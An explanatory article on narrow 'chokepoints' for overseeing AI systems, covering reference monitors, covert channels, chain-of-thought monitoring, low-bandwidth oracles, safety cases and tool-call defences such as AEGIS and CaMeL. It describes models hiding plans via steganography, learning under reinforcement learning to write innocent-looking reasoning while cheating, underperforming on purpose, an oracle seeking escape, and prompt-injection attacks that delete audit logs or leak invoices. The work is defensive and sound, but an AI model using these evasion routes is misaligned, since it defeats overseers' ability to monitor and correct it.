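# Narrow Chokepoints for Monitoring Capable AI Systems

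## Background: AI agents, written reasoning and guarded interfaces

In AI safety, a chokepoint is a narrow interface through which everything consequential that an AI system does has to pass, so that a reviewer can check it there. The interface might be the short list of commands that an AI assistant can send to a company's email server, or the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The reviewer may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model. Chokepoints are appealing because the inside of a modern AI system consists of billions of numbers, set by a training process rather than written by engineers, and is close to unreadable. If the system can affect the world only through one narrow interface, the reviewer can monitor that interface without having to interpret the numbers.

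Computer security engineers worked out most of the ideas behind narrow chokepoints in the early 1970s, for machines unrelated to AI. Understanding how those ideas apply to AI systems requires some knowledge of how language models produce text and take actions.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model writes text, code or commands one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of interconnected processing units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Most leading models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. Its characteristic part is attention, which lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of the text so far. When the model processes the word "she",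 for instance, it can use information from a name three sentences back.

A small language model might have 22 layers. Text enters the first layer as lists of numbers, one list for each token. Each layer transforms these lists and passes them to the next, and after the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities. As *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes, the full sequence, including the new token, then goes back through the model to produce the next one. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes through the layers.

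During each pass through a transformer, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that later layers can get a result back to earlier ones only by writing it out as a token.

Some newer models depart from this picture. In a looped transformer, the output of a group of layers goes straight back into the same group, with no token in between. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs each token through the same 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of processing from 22 layers of weights (Raschka, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought this highly likely but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that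 the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023.

### Training, and why models write out their reasoning

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model tries to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. To predict human text well, a model has to use words roughly as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the main reason to expect that people can read what a model writes to itself. The model starts out with what they call a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use words to mean what a human writer would mean by them.

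Later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The model attempts a problem, usually many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes a clear example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers graded attempts with fixed rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether the code ran correctly and whether the output was in the required format. They avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a model under heavy training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

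Under those rules, the model's reward did not depend on how it reached its answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the full version, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added further training stages, with a reward for keeping to one language.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that it writes for itself while it works towards an answer or an action. Researchers first found that prompting a model to think aloud improved its results. Developers then began to train for it, which produced reasoning models that may write many pages before giving a one-line answer. In Kahn's account, the text goes to a scratch pad, which the model reads back in to work out its next steps. Much recent progress has come from this written reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the number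 of layers in open models has grown slowly over recent years, while developers have got longer computations out of them by letting them write more.

Training rewards a model for answers that look helpful and harmless, so a reviewer who reads only the answers learns mostly that the model can produce acceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues explain that when developers don't grade the chain of thought itself, reinforcement learning shapes it only through its contribution to the final result, much as it shapes the numbers inside the network. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. They propose an automated reviewer that reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer could then block the model's response, replace it with a safer action,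 or investigate further.

### Agents and tool calls

A model that only writes text depends on someone else to act on that text. It becomes an agent when developers connect its output to other software so that it can carry out tasks in the world with limited human oversight. The connection runs through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or run a program. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The model emits a request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

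Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a simple example in which the model writes to the user that it will check the current weather in San Francisco. It then writes a block containing the tool's name ("get_weather"), the location, the unit (Celsius) and an identifying code, and stops. The developer's program extracts the name and inputs from the block, runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads as further tokens before it continues.

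Other agents operate a whole computer. Raschka describes the loop that developers use to train them. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a screenshot, the model replies with mouse and keyboard actions, and the software performs these and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and the outcome serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. A weather request has only a couple of blanks to fill in, whereas a mouse and keyboard let the model do nearly everything a person could do at that machine. In both cases, though, ordinary software carries out the actions the model requests, so it can block an action before it happens.

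### The reference monitor

Security engineers came to focus on this same moment while working on a different problem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, some with none at all, to share one computer. It had to assume that one of them might be hostile and able to write his own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's findings on the problem. The panel had a low opinion of the systems then on sale. Every known "tiger team", a group assigned to test a system by trying to break into it, had succeeded. Repairing the holes a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all, and even a team that failed would have shown only that it had not found a way in.

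The panel wanted a design that engineers could prove secure, and it built its proposal around the reference monitor. Under this scheme, each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, a mechanism compares the attempt with a list of what that user or program may do. One can draw the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

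- It must always be invoked, so that no program gets at anything without the check.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can approve its own requests.
- It must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two.

Opening a document on a laptop shows what each requirement is for. A word processor normally sends the operating system a request, known as a system call, rather than reading the file from the disk itself. The operating system checks whether the user may read the file, then returns either its contents or an error. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the reference monitor as the part of the operating system that enforces such decisions.

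Suppose the same laptop also has a backup program that may read any file without a lookup and that copies files for any program on request. The word processor can then get a forbidden document through the backup program without the user's permissions being checked, so the check is not always invoked. If instead any program can edit the list of permissions, the check is open to tampering, and the word processor can add itself to the list and receive the file. And if the code that does the lookup is scattered through a few hundred thousand lines of other code, engineers can't examine all of it, and either of these faults may go unnoticed for years.

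Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III, and it failed all of them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write data, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that memory check switched off. The supervisor could itself be regarded as the checking mechanism, but with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system did not resist tampering.

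Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, an entry in a current catalogue of security controls, still repeats these requirements almost word for word.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the first requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers startup, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also made Saltzer and Schroeder wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because such a system will keep allowing access after the permission has changed unless the stored result is updated.

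Saltzer and Schroeder saw why such rules are hard to satisfy. Preventing every unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use provides little evidence, because people doing their work don't usually try improper routes. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore also asked for small, simple mechanisms that engineers can inspect line by line. They worried too that a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat could give people false confidence in the whole system around it.

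### Confinement and the covert channel

A reference monitor controls which files a program may read, but not what the program does with their contents. Lampson (1973) named this second problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Suppose a customer runs someone else's program and must give it confidential data for it to be useful. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but there will generally be no sign of a leak if it does its job perfectly and also passes the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer.

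Lampson listed ways a program might get data out. The crude ones are writing the data to a file the owner can read and sending the owner a message. Billing is harder to spot: an owner who charges for the service must see a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

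A program can also leak data through file locks. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The leaking program opens a certain file to signal a one, or leaves it closed to signal a zero, and the owner's program tries to open the same file and sees whether it gets an error. With two more files used the same way to signal "bit sent" and "bit received", the pair can pass a stream of data of any length without writing anything to each other.

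In the last example on Lampson's list, a program can send a message without files by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use. Another program on the same machine can detect the signal from changes in its own speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory guarantees that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all. Later engineers used the term more broadly. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for the Multics operating system, includes cases where one program fills up a shared resource and another checks whether it is full.

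A totally isolated program, which cannot call any other program, including the operating system, cannot leak information, but Lampson considered this rule quite impractical. He proposed that the customer should fix in advance what goes into the bill and the pattern of load on the machine, and that the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity to hide the signal. Where that is too inefficient, he suggested, a customer who can tolerate some leakage could accept a limit on how much information the covert channels carry.

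Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel, replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close the ordinary channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance by an unreasonable amount.

### Guarded interfaces in AI

Like Lampson's borrowed program, an AI agent with access to somebody's mailbox is both useful and risky because of the data it can see. But an engineer could in principle read and certify the borrowed program's code. Nobody can yet do that with a language model's weights, so safety depends more on the interface.

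The table lists the AI designs that put a check at such an interface. Control protocols, in the last row, are ways to get useful work out of a model its operator does not trust.

| Design | What must cross the interface | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools | Tool calls: each request to read data or to act on other software | A program with fixed rules, sometimes with an AI model or a person who approves requests |
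| Chain of thought | The reasoning that the model writes on its way to an answer or action | Usually another language model, with people reading the cases it flags |
| Concept bottlenecks | Values for concepts that people have named, from which alone the model makes its final prediction | A person who knows the subject and can correct a wrong value |
| Factored cognition | Small questions and their answers, after someone has split up a larger task | People or AI models, each of whom sees one piece with little context |
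| Control protocols | The actions that the untrusted model proposes, often with its chain of thought | A weaker model that the operator does trust, and people with limited time |

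## What a chokepoint is and the argument for relying on one

A check at an interface does little good if the system has some other way to act, so an exact definition of a chokepoint must cover every way it could act. Engineers can draw the system as a graph. The nodes are the steps of the computation and the files or programs that pass on results, and arrows show which nodes can influence which others. The engineers then mark the nodes where the system decides what to do and the nodes that represent effects somebody cares about, such as money leaving a bank. A set of nodes is a cut if removing it leaves no path from the decisions to the effects. A chokepoint is a cut small enough to check, with a reviewer who checks whatever crosses it before it can take effect.

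Suppose a company's language model reads invoices and requests payments. An accounting program looks up each supplier's bank account in a list and sends an instruction to the bank. The payment request is a cut if it is the model's only way to influence anything, but not if the model can also edit the list. The model could then change an account number, and a person who read the request "pay Supplier 14 $2,000" would see nothing wrong. The company could fix this by checking the instruction that the accounting program sends to the bank instead, because both routes pass through it.

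Routes don't always share a step. A theorem of graph theory from 1927 implies that the number of nodes in the smallest cut equals the largest number of routes that have no step in common. If developers give the payments assistant a web browser that is separate from the accounting program, the reviewer has to check at least one more place.

A chokepoint has to be readable and narrow as well as a cut. The numbers in a language model's last layer are a cut, because everything the model writes passes through that layer, but nobody can read them and there are a great many. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits. The internal state of a model with 2,560 numbers at each position comes to about 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as much.

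### Probes, logs, answer filters and compressors

Several other safety tools look like chokepoints. One is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer and turns it into a probability, for example that the model is lying. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internals held, and later turned them into safety monitors. These monitors add little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. Probes can also pick up things that no reader of the model's text would see. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that they detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model never put into words.

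In the graph, though, an arrow runs from the model to the probe and none leaves the probe, so deleting the probe doesn't change how the model acts. Nothing forces the model's scheming to pass through the activations that the probe reads, either. If a developer connects the probe to a gate that holds back suspicious tool calls, the gate is the chokepoint and the probe supplies evidence to the reviewer.

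A log is also a side branch if actions can take effect before anyone reads it. Someone who reads Friday's log on Monday may learn that the money has gone. But if the bank holds all payments until Tuesday and the reader can cancel them, the log review is on the path to payment and counts as a chokepoint.

A filter on final answers is a chokepoint for a chatbot that can only answer, but usually not for an agent, which may have made forty tool calls before it writes a final answer.

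Some bottlenecks exist only to save computation. When an agent searches the web, the results soon take up most of the text it has to read. In *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compress each batch of results into a few latent tokens, lists of numbers that replace words in the agent's input. Their agents used 70% to 89% fewer tokens and answered questions more accurately. Everything the agent learned from a search had to pass through those few positions, so they were a cut between the search engine and the agent. But the latent tokens were optimized for whether the agent still took the right next action, not for readability.

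Latent tokens are not necessarily a narrow channel. Liu and colleagues calculate that *n* text tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| can carry at most *n* log₂|V| bits, while *m* latent tokens can carry at most *m* × *d* × log₂*B* bits. Here *d* is how many numbers in each token carry information independently, and *B* is how many distinguishable values each number can take. If *d* is 100 and *B* is 16, one latent token could carry up to 400 bits.

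### Borderline cases

Written reasoning produces the hardest cases. Sheffield and colleagues consider a design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes ordinary tokens but also passes internal numbers from each step to the next. The tokens are no harder to read than before, but they are no longer a cut, because the model can carry its reasoning forward in the internal numbers.

In another of their cases, the model picks several tokens at each step, and the software adds together the lists of numbers that represent those tokens and feeds the sum back in. Sheffield and colleagues don't count these tokens as readable, even though everything crosses the interface and a reviewer could print them out, because such sums did not appear in pretraining and have no clear counterpart in language. Whether a token is readable thus depends partly on what the next stage of computation does with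 it. They also exclude text from a natural language autoencoder, a model that describes another model's internal state in words, if it was strongly trained to fit as much of that state as possible into the text. A reviewer who reads such text as English may miss most of the information in it.

An ordinary chain of thought is also a borderline case. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph in which the prompt leads to the chain of thought, and both lead to the answer. The chain of thought isn't a cut because an arrow also goes directly from the prompt to the answer. On an easy question, the model can work out the answer without the chain of thought, which can then contain anything. The chain of thought is a chokepoint only for tasks that need more steps than the model can do silently, and opaque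 serial depth is an attempt to measure how many steps the model can do silently.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to decide whether a node is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest either asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that node's contents alone, or looking at what training optimised the node to do. Sheffield and colleagues use a permissive form of the second method so that developers can apply it before training starts. As a result, a chain of thought still qualifies under their rule even if later training has made it illegible.

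### How much a narrow interface can carry

The appeal of narrowness rests on a result from information theory. Let X be whatever the system knows or intends, Z what crosses the interface, and Y what happens afterwards. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If X can affect Y only through Z, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ log₂|Z|

where |Z| is the number of different messages that can cross. The left-hand inequality holds because no processing of Z, however clever, can add information about X that Z doesn't contain. The right-hand one holds because a choice among |Z| messages can settle at most log₂|Z| yes-or-no questions. That number is the interface's capacity.

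A system that may send only one of 1,024 fixed messages can convey at most 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If it may instead write 1,000 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and the whole text carries up to about 15,600 bits. Text that has to read like normal English carries much less.

The calculation is correct only if Z includes everything that Y can respond to. A system that can choose in which second of a minute to send its message has 60 times as many options, which adds 5.9 bits through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. The total also grows with repeated use, so a hundred messages of 10 bits each can carry 1,000 bits.

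Counting the possible messages is safer than estimating how much information they carry on average. For example, two faulty programs might leak an 80-bit password. Program A always reveals 10 bits, while program B reveals the whole password one time in eight and otherwise nothing. Both leak 10 bits on average, but only program B gives a thief a realistic chance of logging in. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) raises this objection to averages for cases where an adversary sees only one output, and describes measures based on the adversary's chance of guessing the secret. If there are only 1,024 possible messages, seeing one can multiply that chance by at most 1,024.

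When the harm is data getting out, a limit on capacity limits the harm directly. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its models' weights, because the weights are so large that copying them out would take long enough for the company to notice. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 18 days to leave over a connection capped at 10 million bits a second.

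In most cases, however, a chokepoint's capacity limits how much information passes through it but not how much harm that information can do. In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in the bank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, and to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The choice between sending the principal to that account and sending it to the lenders is one bit of information. The principal went to the lenders by mistake, as the judge Jesse Furman (2021) recounts in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

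A narrow interface gives the reviewer a short list of messages to study. At five minutes each, a person can review 1,024 messages in about 85 hours, whereas the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits. The reviewer still has to know the circumstances in which each message will arrive, because a message such as "approve" is harmless for most transfers but ruinous for a few.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

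In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the chokepoint about as narrow as it can be. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape from confinement above everything else, and that at least one message it could write would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle with no limits on what it can write will write that message.

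The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers, and its designers have made sure that no answer on the list could lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that.

The oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but add up to an escape. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which stock will do best over the next week. If there are *N* companies and the oracle's choice ranks *r*th, the oracle receives a reward of (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), so the best pick earns 1 and the worst earns 0, and the episode ends. Investors who hear the answer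 may buy the stock and make the prediction come true, so Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

Designers could run several oracles to get a longer answer than they would trust from one. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem with this if the designers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. But if the designers can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message.

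These restrictions make an oracle much less useful. A low-bandwidth oracle can't write a program, draft a contract, or explain its answer. Somebody has to list the possible answers beforehand and find a way to score them. For an oracle that chooses among research proposals, for instance, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a proposal picked at random, so that the two can be compared.

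The safety of the design also depends on an estimate of the shortest dangerous message, which seems hard to make with confidence. The only danger in their model is escape. But if a "yes" from the oracle released a payment, the oracle could do the kind of damage Citibank suffered without leaving its box.

### The five premises

Most systems that people want to use need a much wider interface than the oracle's, so their developers can't rely on narrowness alone. The argument for relying on a chokepoint then has five premises:

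1. Everything consequential that the system does crosses the interface. This is coverage.
2. Nothing consequential crosses in a form that the reviewer can't see. In other words, there is no consequential leakage.
3. The reviewer can recognise what matters in what does cross openly.
4. All of this stays true as developers go on training the system.
5. If every part that crosses passes its check, the whole is safe.

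If all five are true, the reviewer will catch anything seriously harmful before it takes effect.

If coverage fails, harm can bypass even a perfect reviewer. Coverage can hold for two reasons. Engineers can enforce it with a reference monitor, by connecting the model to nothing except the interface. Or the system may be unable to do the work any other way. Korbak and colleagues separate tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from those on which it merely tends to. They think monitoring could reliably detect serious misbehaviour on the first kind of task, but that on the second it will catch some misbehaviour without being generally robust. A more capable model still can't use a connection that doesn't exist, though it may find one that the engineers overlooked. But coverage that depends on the model needing to write shrinks whenever the model learns to do more without writing.

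Information can leak past the reviewer even with full coverage. The payments assistant could hide a signal in the cents of a payment, as Lampson's borrowed program could hide one in a bill. Capacity limits how much can leak this way, but in a chain of thought several pages long, the limit is too high to offer much protection.

Anwar and colleagues bound how much reading the chain of thought can help a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether a model's program cheats on its tests. The best possible reviewer who reads both the prompt and the chain of thought is more accurate than the best possible reviewer who reads only the prompt by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information that the chain of thought adds about whether the program cheats. A chain of thought can reveal a lot about the program and still have *I* equal to zero, for example if it specifies every variable name but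 contains no hint about cheating.

Real reviewers do worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The information gap comes from misjudging what the model will do, given what it has written. The elicitation error comes from misjudging the behaviour itself, which can happen even when the reviewer knows exactly what the model did. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which aren't good at hiding meaning in text. Using a copy of the model as its own reviewer would remove the information gap, but would require trusting the copy. Either kind of misjudgment can let visible evidence cross the interface without anyone acting on it.

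Training can undo any of this. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with grading that was deliberately flawed to accept any negative number as correct. A second model read the reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. The trained model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a cheating answer. If the stability premise is false, tests that a chokepoint passed last month are weak evidence about the model running today.

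The last premise is that parts which are each safe add up to a safe whole, but a reviewer can correctly approve every part and still let through a harmful whole. For example, if only payments over $5,000 need a director's signature, ten payments of $4,900 can go to the same supplier without one, and each may look fine. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two 5-bit oracles present the same problem.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five are true. The premises aren't independent, since one bad training run could both cause leakage and fool the reviewer. If any premise is false, the developer can no longer point to the chokepoint as the reason the system is safe, although the system may never misbehave, or another safeguard may stop it if it does.

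### The externalized-reasoning argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) make an argument of this kind about written reasoning, called the externalized-reasoning argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting, and several British industries already use such cases. The externalized-reasoning argument claims that the AI system can't cause a catastrophe without writing down a dangerous plan, and that if it writes one down, somebody will catch it and stop it.

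Clymer and colleagues list three ways a dangerous plan could get past the reviewer. The system might not need to write the plan down (a failure of coverage). It might hide the plan in text that looks innocent, which is called steganography (a failure of leakage). Or the plan might be so complex that the reviewer doesn't see the danger, even though the system hasn't tried to hide it (a failure of recognition). For each, they propose that developers try to fine-tune the system to get past the reviewer in that way. If determined training can't produce the evasion, that is evidence that the system can't manage it alone.

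Their list leaves out stability and composition. The fine-tuning test partly covers stability, because a system that can't learn to evade the reviewer when developers try to teach it probably won't learn by accident. Developers would have to repeat the test as the model changed, though. They address composition elsewhere in their framework, where they ask developers to assess each subsystem by itself and then how subsystems could cause harm together.

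Clymer and colleagues also rated their arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give at best, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. They rated externalized reasoning high on the first two criteria and moderate on the third. They rated arguments from interpretability, the study of a model's internals, as less practical but better suited to very powerful systems, because in principle these arguments account for all of the model's computation. They considered isolation, which confines a system to a few channels, practical but limited, since most cognitive work requires interacting with the world.

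They were less optimistic about using externalized reasoning to show that a system isn't merely pretending to be well behaved. They thought models were already close to being able to scheme without writing anything, but hoped that a model would still need several written steps to tell a real opportunity to misbehave from a trap set by its developers. They were writing in March 2024, before reasoning models came into wide use.

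*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) adapts the argument to reasoning models. Developers would first show that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't use its chain of thought, and then that a reviewer can detect any dangerous ability that the chain of thought makes possible. This version doesn't require the written reasoning to be faithful in general, so the model may write irrelevant things or do harmless work without writing it down. Any way the model could cause a catastrophe without readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

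Testing a model without a chain of thought requires more than switching off its scratch pad, because the model can still reason in its reply to the user. The test can also underestimate the model's ability. Some models do better when allowed to write meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra positions to compute in, and a model might underperform on purpose.

To show that a reviewer can detect the rest, a developer has to decide how much help to give a model that is trying to evade review. Schulz describes experiments in which researchers gave models increasing help, from an explanation of the monitoring to reinforcement learning against the reviewer. With enough reinforcement learning, the models evaded review completely. He would assume that a widely used model has seen any prompt that could teach it to evade, since it is likely to read the research papers that describe the methods.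 Reinforcement learning is harder to account for, because a developer would have to show that ordinary training had put much less pressure on the chain of thought than the experiments did. Schulz considers how to make that comparison rigorously an open problem.

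## Restricted tools: whether every action passes the check

A safety case that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning needs an estimate of what the model can do without writing anything down. Checking tool calls doesn't require this estimate, because the software that carries out a call can refuse it however capable the model is. As with a reference monitor, whether the check covers every action then depends on how engineers have connected the model to everything else, and they can inspect and change those connections.

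### A checked tool call, step by step

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a checker of this kind, released for anyone to use. In the paper's introductory example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback. An attacker has hidden instructions in one of the comments, and the model responds with a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. Many agent systems would pass this command on to the database. Aegis puts the call through five steps.

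1. Request. Aegis adds its own code to the software library through which the agent talks to the language model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, this code sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway, and suspends the agent until the gateway answers.
2. Parsing. The gateway pulls every piece of text out of the arguments, including text nested in lists within lists, down to 32 levels and up to 10,000 pieces. If a call goes over either limit, the gateway marks it as suspicious, because it has not read all of it.
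3. Decision. The gateway compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then with the operator's rules about what each tool may receive. It gives the content more weight than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass just by having a harmless label. It blocks calls that break a rule, allows those it rates as low or medium risk, and holds the rest for up to five minutes while a person decides.
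4. Execution. The tool runs if the gateway or the person has allowed the call. It must receive exactly the call that the gateway examined and must interpret it the same way, or else the approval was for something different.
5. Record. Aegis signs an entry for each decision and includes in it a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that nobody can alter the history later without breaking the chain.

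A refusal also conveys information to the agent, which learns a little about where the limits are.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks drawn from published catalogues of known techniques and earlier benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is hardly noticeable because a language model usually takes a second or more to reply.

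The 48 blocked attacks are weaker evidence than they look. They came from the same families of known techniques that the patterns describe, so they were not a random sample of all attacks, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. Even with a random sample, a checker that missed 6% of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking 48 in a row. False alarms also add up over a long task. If each harmless call has a 1.2% chance of setting one off, an agent that makes forty harmless calls has about a 38% chance of at least one interruption.

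Aegis also misses some calls, as its developers acknowledge. It intercepts calls with code inside the agent's own software, so it doesn't stop calls that bypass that software. An agent that can run its own programs might contact the database directly. The operator could make such direct connections fail by giving the database password only to the gateway.

### Prompt injection

The attack in the customer feedback example is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request, web pages and emails as one sequence of tokens, and has only its training to help it judge which parts to obey. An attacker therefore does not need access to the user's computer, and may only need to send the user an email.

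Developers can try to make the model more resistant to planted instructions, for instance by repeating the user's request after each tool result so that the model doesn't lose track of it. *CapLite* (2026) includes a test of this defence with eight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work, banking and travel booking while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The attacks still succeeded in 969 of 7,432 attempts (13%), which is a high rate for an assistant that reads a hundred emails a day from strangers.

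A defence outside the model is designed on the assumption that some injections will fool the model, so its effectiveness depends on what a fooled model can do.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design that makes this assumption. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes CaMeL's two language models, a planner and a reader, and its interpreter. The planner takes the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. The reader extracts information from untrusted sources, such as emails and web pages, and has no tools. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the planner's program and makes the tool calls.

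Suppose a user writes to an email assistant: "Priya emailed me the new office address. Please send it to Tom." The planner has not seen any emails. It writes something like this:

```
mail    = find_latest_email(sender="Priya")
address = ask_reader("What is the new office address?", mail)
tom     = look_up_contact("Tom")
send_email(to=tom, body=address)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the email with a tag, called a capability, that records where the text came from and who may see it. On the second line, it passes the email to the reader. Suppose an attacker has got into Priya's account and added a sentence telling the assistant to send the user's last ten invoices to a stranger. The reader may well be fooled, but it can't send anything. The interpreter puts the reader's answer in the variable `address`, with a tag showing that it came from Priya's email, rather than returning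 it to the planner as something to act on. The third line gets Tom's details from the user's own contacts.

Before the interpreter runs the last line, it applies a policy, a small function the operator wrote for the email tool. The policy might require that the recipient come from the user's request or contacts, and that the recipient be allowed to see everything in the message. Tom meets both conditions, so the interpreter sends the email. If the user had asked the assistant to send the address to "whoever Priya mentions", the recipient would be tagged as coming from Priya's email, and the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the user first.

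The attacker can still change the value that the reader returns, so Tom could receive a false address. Simon Willison proposed the first half of this design in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads, but his version left such values unchecked. CaMeL's tags let a policy treat them as untrusted. A wrong office address may cost somebody a taxi fare, but a wrong bank account number for a supplier could be enough to commit fraud, so a sensible policy for payments would not accept an account number that came from an email.

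### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with five models and two kinds of attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the agent completed 63.2% of its tasks when it was not under attack. One kind of attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and the other 34.7%. With CaMeL, both rates fell to 0.3%, but the agent completed only 28.1% of its tasks, less than half as many as without it.

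The loss was smaller when the agent was under attack, because injections also divert an undefended agent from its tasks. Under the first kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.1% of its tasks without a defence and 30.8% with CaMeL. Someone who expects frequent attacks therefore loses less by using CaMeL than the headline comparison suggests.

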